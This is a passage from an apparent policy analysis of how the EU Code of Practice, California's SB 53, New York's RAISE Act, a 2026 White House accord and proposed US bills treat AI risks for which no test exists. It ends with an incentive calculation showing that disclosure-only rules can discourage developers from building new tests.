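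Casper and his colleagues classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer, and 179 of those met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company had publicly linked to the finding. They documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

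These figures measure public evidence of a response, which companies have little reason to provide. A developer may fix a problem quietly or without crediting the people who found it. But even if companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, 43% of the significant findings would still lack a proper response.

The study is probably less informative about untested categories than about tested ones. It counted a finding as adverse only if it pointed to a hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks, so it might not have counted findings about risks that no framework covers. Casper and his colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes.

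### The EU Code of Practice

Developers can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements on systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following the Code is not conclusive evidence that they comply with the Act.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code. Signatories must always consider four risks, even if one is hard to measure: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

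Signatories to the Code must also search for other risks. They first list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's suggested examples include risks to public mental health and democratic processes, and the concentration of power. Signatories must consider past incidents, near misses and information from the Commission's AI Office. They then keep the systemic risks, meaning those that are specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

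This leaves developers considerable discretion. Emotional reliance on chatbots, for example, belongs on the first list as a risk to mental health. A developer could remove it by arguing that much weaker chatbots also cause it, so it isn't specific to advanced capabilities. The developer would have to describe its selection process to the AI Office, which could disagree.

Every risk that stays on the list needs an assessment, whether or not anyone has a test for it:

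| Step | What the signatory must do | What it can use if there is no test set |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information that doesn't depend on the model | Search as widely as the risk warrants | Literature reviews, incident records, forecasts, expert panels, interviews with people affected |
| Evaluate the model | Use state-of-the-art methods, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour | Red-teaming, uplift trials, simulations, stand-in tests for classified subjects |
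| Estimate the risk | Estimate the probability and severity of harm | A rating in words, such as "moderate" |
| Decide whether the risk is acceptable | Apply measurable tiers of danger, with a safety margin | Other criteria, but only for risks outside the four |
| Report to the AI Office | Justify the decision in detail | An account of the uncertainties and assumptions |

The fourth step is the strictest. For each of the four named risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. Tests are weakest for two of these risks, loss of control and manipulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no tiers for manipulation, which seems to conflict with the tier requirement, although the company may have defended its approach to the AI Office in private.

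Other parts of the Code are less strict about immature methods. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, so signatories may use weak methods if researchers have nothing better. The introduction endorses the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet assess completely, but applies it only to conclude that signatories should consider trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. Anthropic's 2025 policy went much further by requiring strict safeguards until the company could rule out the danger.

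The Code requires signatories to set a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in their assessments, such as poor elicitation or a history of inaccurate results. A developer with no test should therefore leave a very wide margin, but the Code doesn't specify how wide.

A developer can't leave a risk unexamined on the grounds that the field is new. Evaluators in a new field can qualify through study or work in a related area instead of three years of direct experience. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators for each systemic risk. If they can't find qualified ones after an early search, such as a 20-business-day public call, they may proceed without them but must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

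Signatories can skip the outside evaluation if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Meeting this condition requires comparing the two models' scores on benchmarks for the specific risk. On a strict reading, a developer can't use this exemption for a risk that has no benchmark, however similar the models are.

A signatory must also update its report if it has reason to think that its justification no longer holds. The Code lists a major improvement in evaluation methods as one such reason. If a university team built the first good test for manipulation, a developer that had relied on expert judgement might have to reassess a model that was already on sale.

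A signatory must therefore mention an untested systemic risk in its reports to the AI Office, but it has to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine developers. The Next Web reported that month that the maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. If nobody knows how to test for a risk, evaluating models is of limited use, and the Commission will mostly have to judge the developer's reasoning.

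### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts much less of the burden on developers. It applies mainly to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train very large models. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a model. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

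The definition of catastrophic risk excludes many categories of risk that have no test. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Swaying an election or making thousands of people dependent on a chatbot would not normally count.

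It is harder for developers to leave out the risk that a model undermines safeguards, because the framework must describe how they handle risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight. But the law doesn't specify what counts as a good assessment. The release report only has to summarise assessments the developer carried out under its own framework, so if the framework requires none for a particular risk, the report doesn't have to include one.

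Under California law, a developer may say nothing about an untested risk in its release report, but it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The state's attorney general could argue that an assurance about "any category we track" is misleading if the company doesn't mention the risks it leaves untracked, but it is uncertain whether a court would agree. Writing "not tested" would be safer than a vague assurance.

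The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework. A company could be fined for not assessing manipulation only if it had promised to. This gives lawyers a reason to advise against adding risk categories that the company doesn't know how to test.

New York's amended RAISE Act will have nearly the same effect from 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the two states require identical frameworks and release reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. Developers will therefore generally be allowed to stay silent about an untested risk under New York law too. The main difference, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), is that New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power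 to make rules. Even without a new law, the department might be able to require developers to list the risks they haven't tested.

### The White House accord and bills in Congress

In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) described the accord as voluntary, and the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reported that it was supposed to be "morally binding".

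SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have now accepted deadlines under the accord, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

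The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will also write the standards themselves. If a company's standards don't mention manipulation, its auditor could approve everything without considering it. None of the accord's dated commitments requires a company to disclose an untested risk.

Congress is considering stronger measures, none of which is law. Transformer reported in December 2026 on three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. If the regulator could withhold approval for lack of evidence, a developer that said nothing about an untested risk would risk being refused. Representative Lori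 Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a duty to disclose such risks would probably have to come from elsewhere.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could ask directly about risks that no test covers. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A developer could be liable for such harm whether or not it had a test for the risk, even if it had said nothing about it.

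### Paperwork or missing tests

Lawmakers can require developers to assess every serious risk, as the EU does for systemic risks, or only to report the assessments they choose to make, as California largely does. Each approach has a weakness.

Requiring developers to assess a risk that no test covers may produce only paperwork. A developer can hold a meeting, rate the probability of harm as "unlikely" and the impact as "high", and write several pages about those two ratings. The AI Office would receive what looks like an assessment, and might be more reassured than if the developer had admitted it didn't know. Writing the document would also take time that safety staff could have spent building a test.

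A duty that covers only existing tests has a different problem, because it rewards companies for not building new ones. Suppose a test for manipulation would cost $5 million and has a 20% chance of giving a bad result, which would delay the release at a cost of $200 million. Building it has an expected cost of:

$5 million + 0.2 × $200 million = $45 million

A company that can release the model without the test saves $45 million. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so a company that was certain to pay it would still save $44 million. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a global turnover of $50 billion is $1.5 billion, so a 3% chance of paying it would cancel the saving.

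Liability could have the same effect. If a manipulative model would cost the company $250 million in damages, and the test would have detected the manipulation, releasing the model untested has an expected cost of $50 million. That makes the test worth building. But victims would have to prove that the model manipulated them, which is difficult for the same reasons that the risk is hard to test.

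These sums leave out a company's other motives, such as its reputation and many employees' wish to know whether the model is safe. Anthropic and OpenAI have both paid for tests that no law required. Still, the paperwork problem seems easier to fix than the incentive problem, because a regulator can send back a bad assessment but can't examine one that a developer never had to write. The Code already helps the AI Office recognise empty assessments by requiring signatories to list foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. If a developer rates manipulation as "unlikely" but can't name any finding that would change the rating, the AI Office has good reason to reject it.
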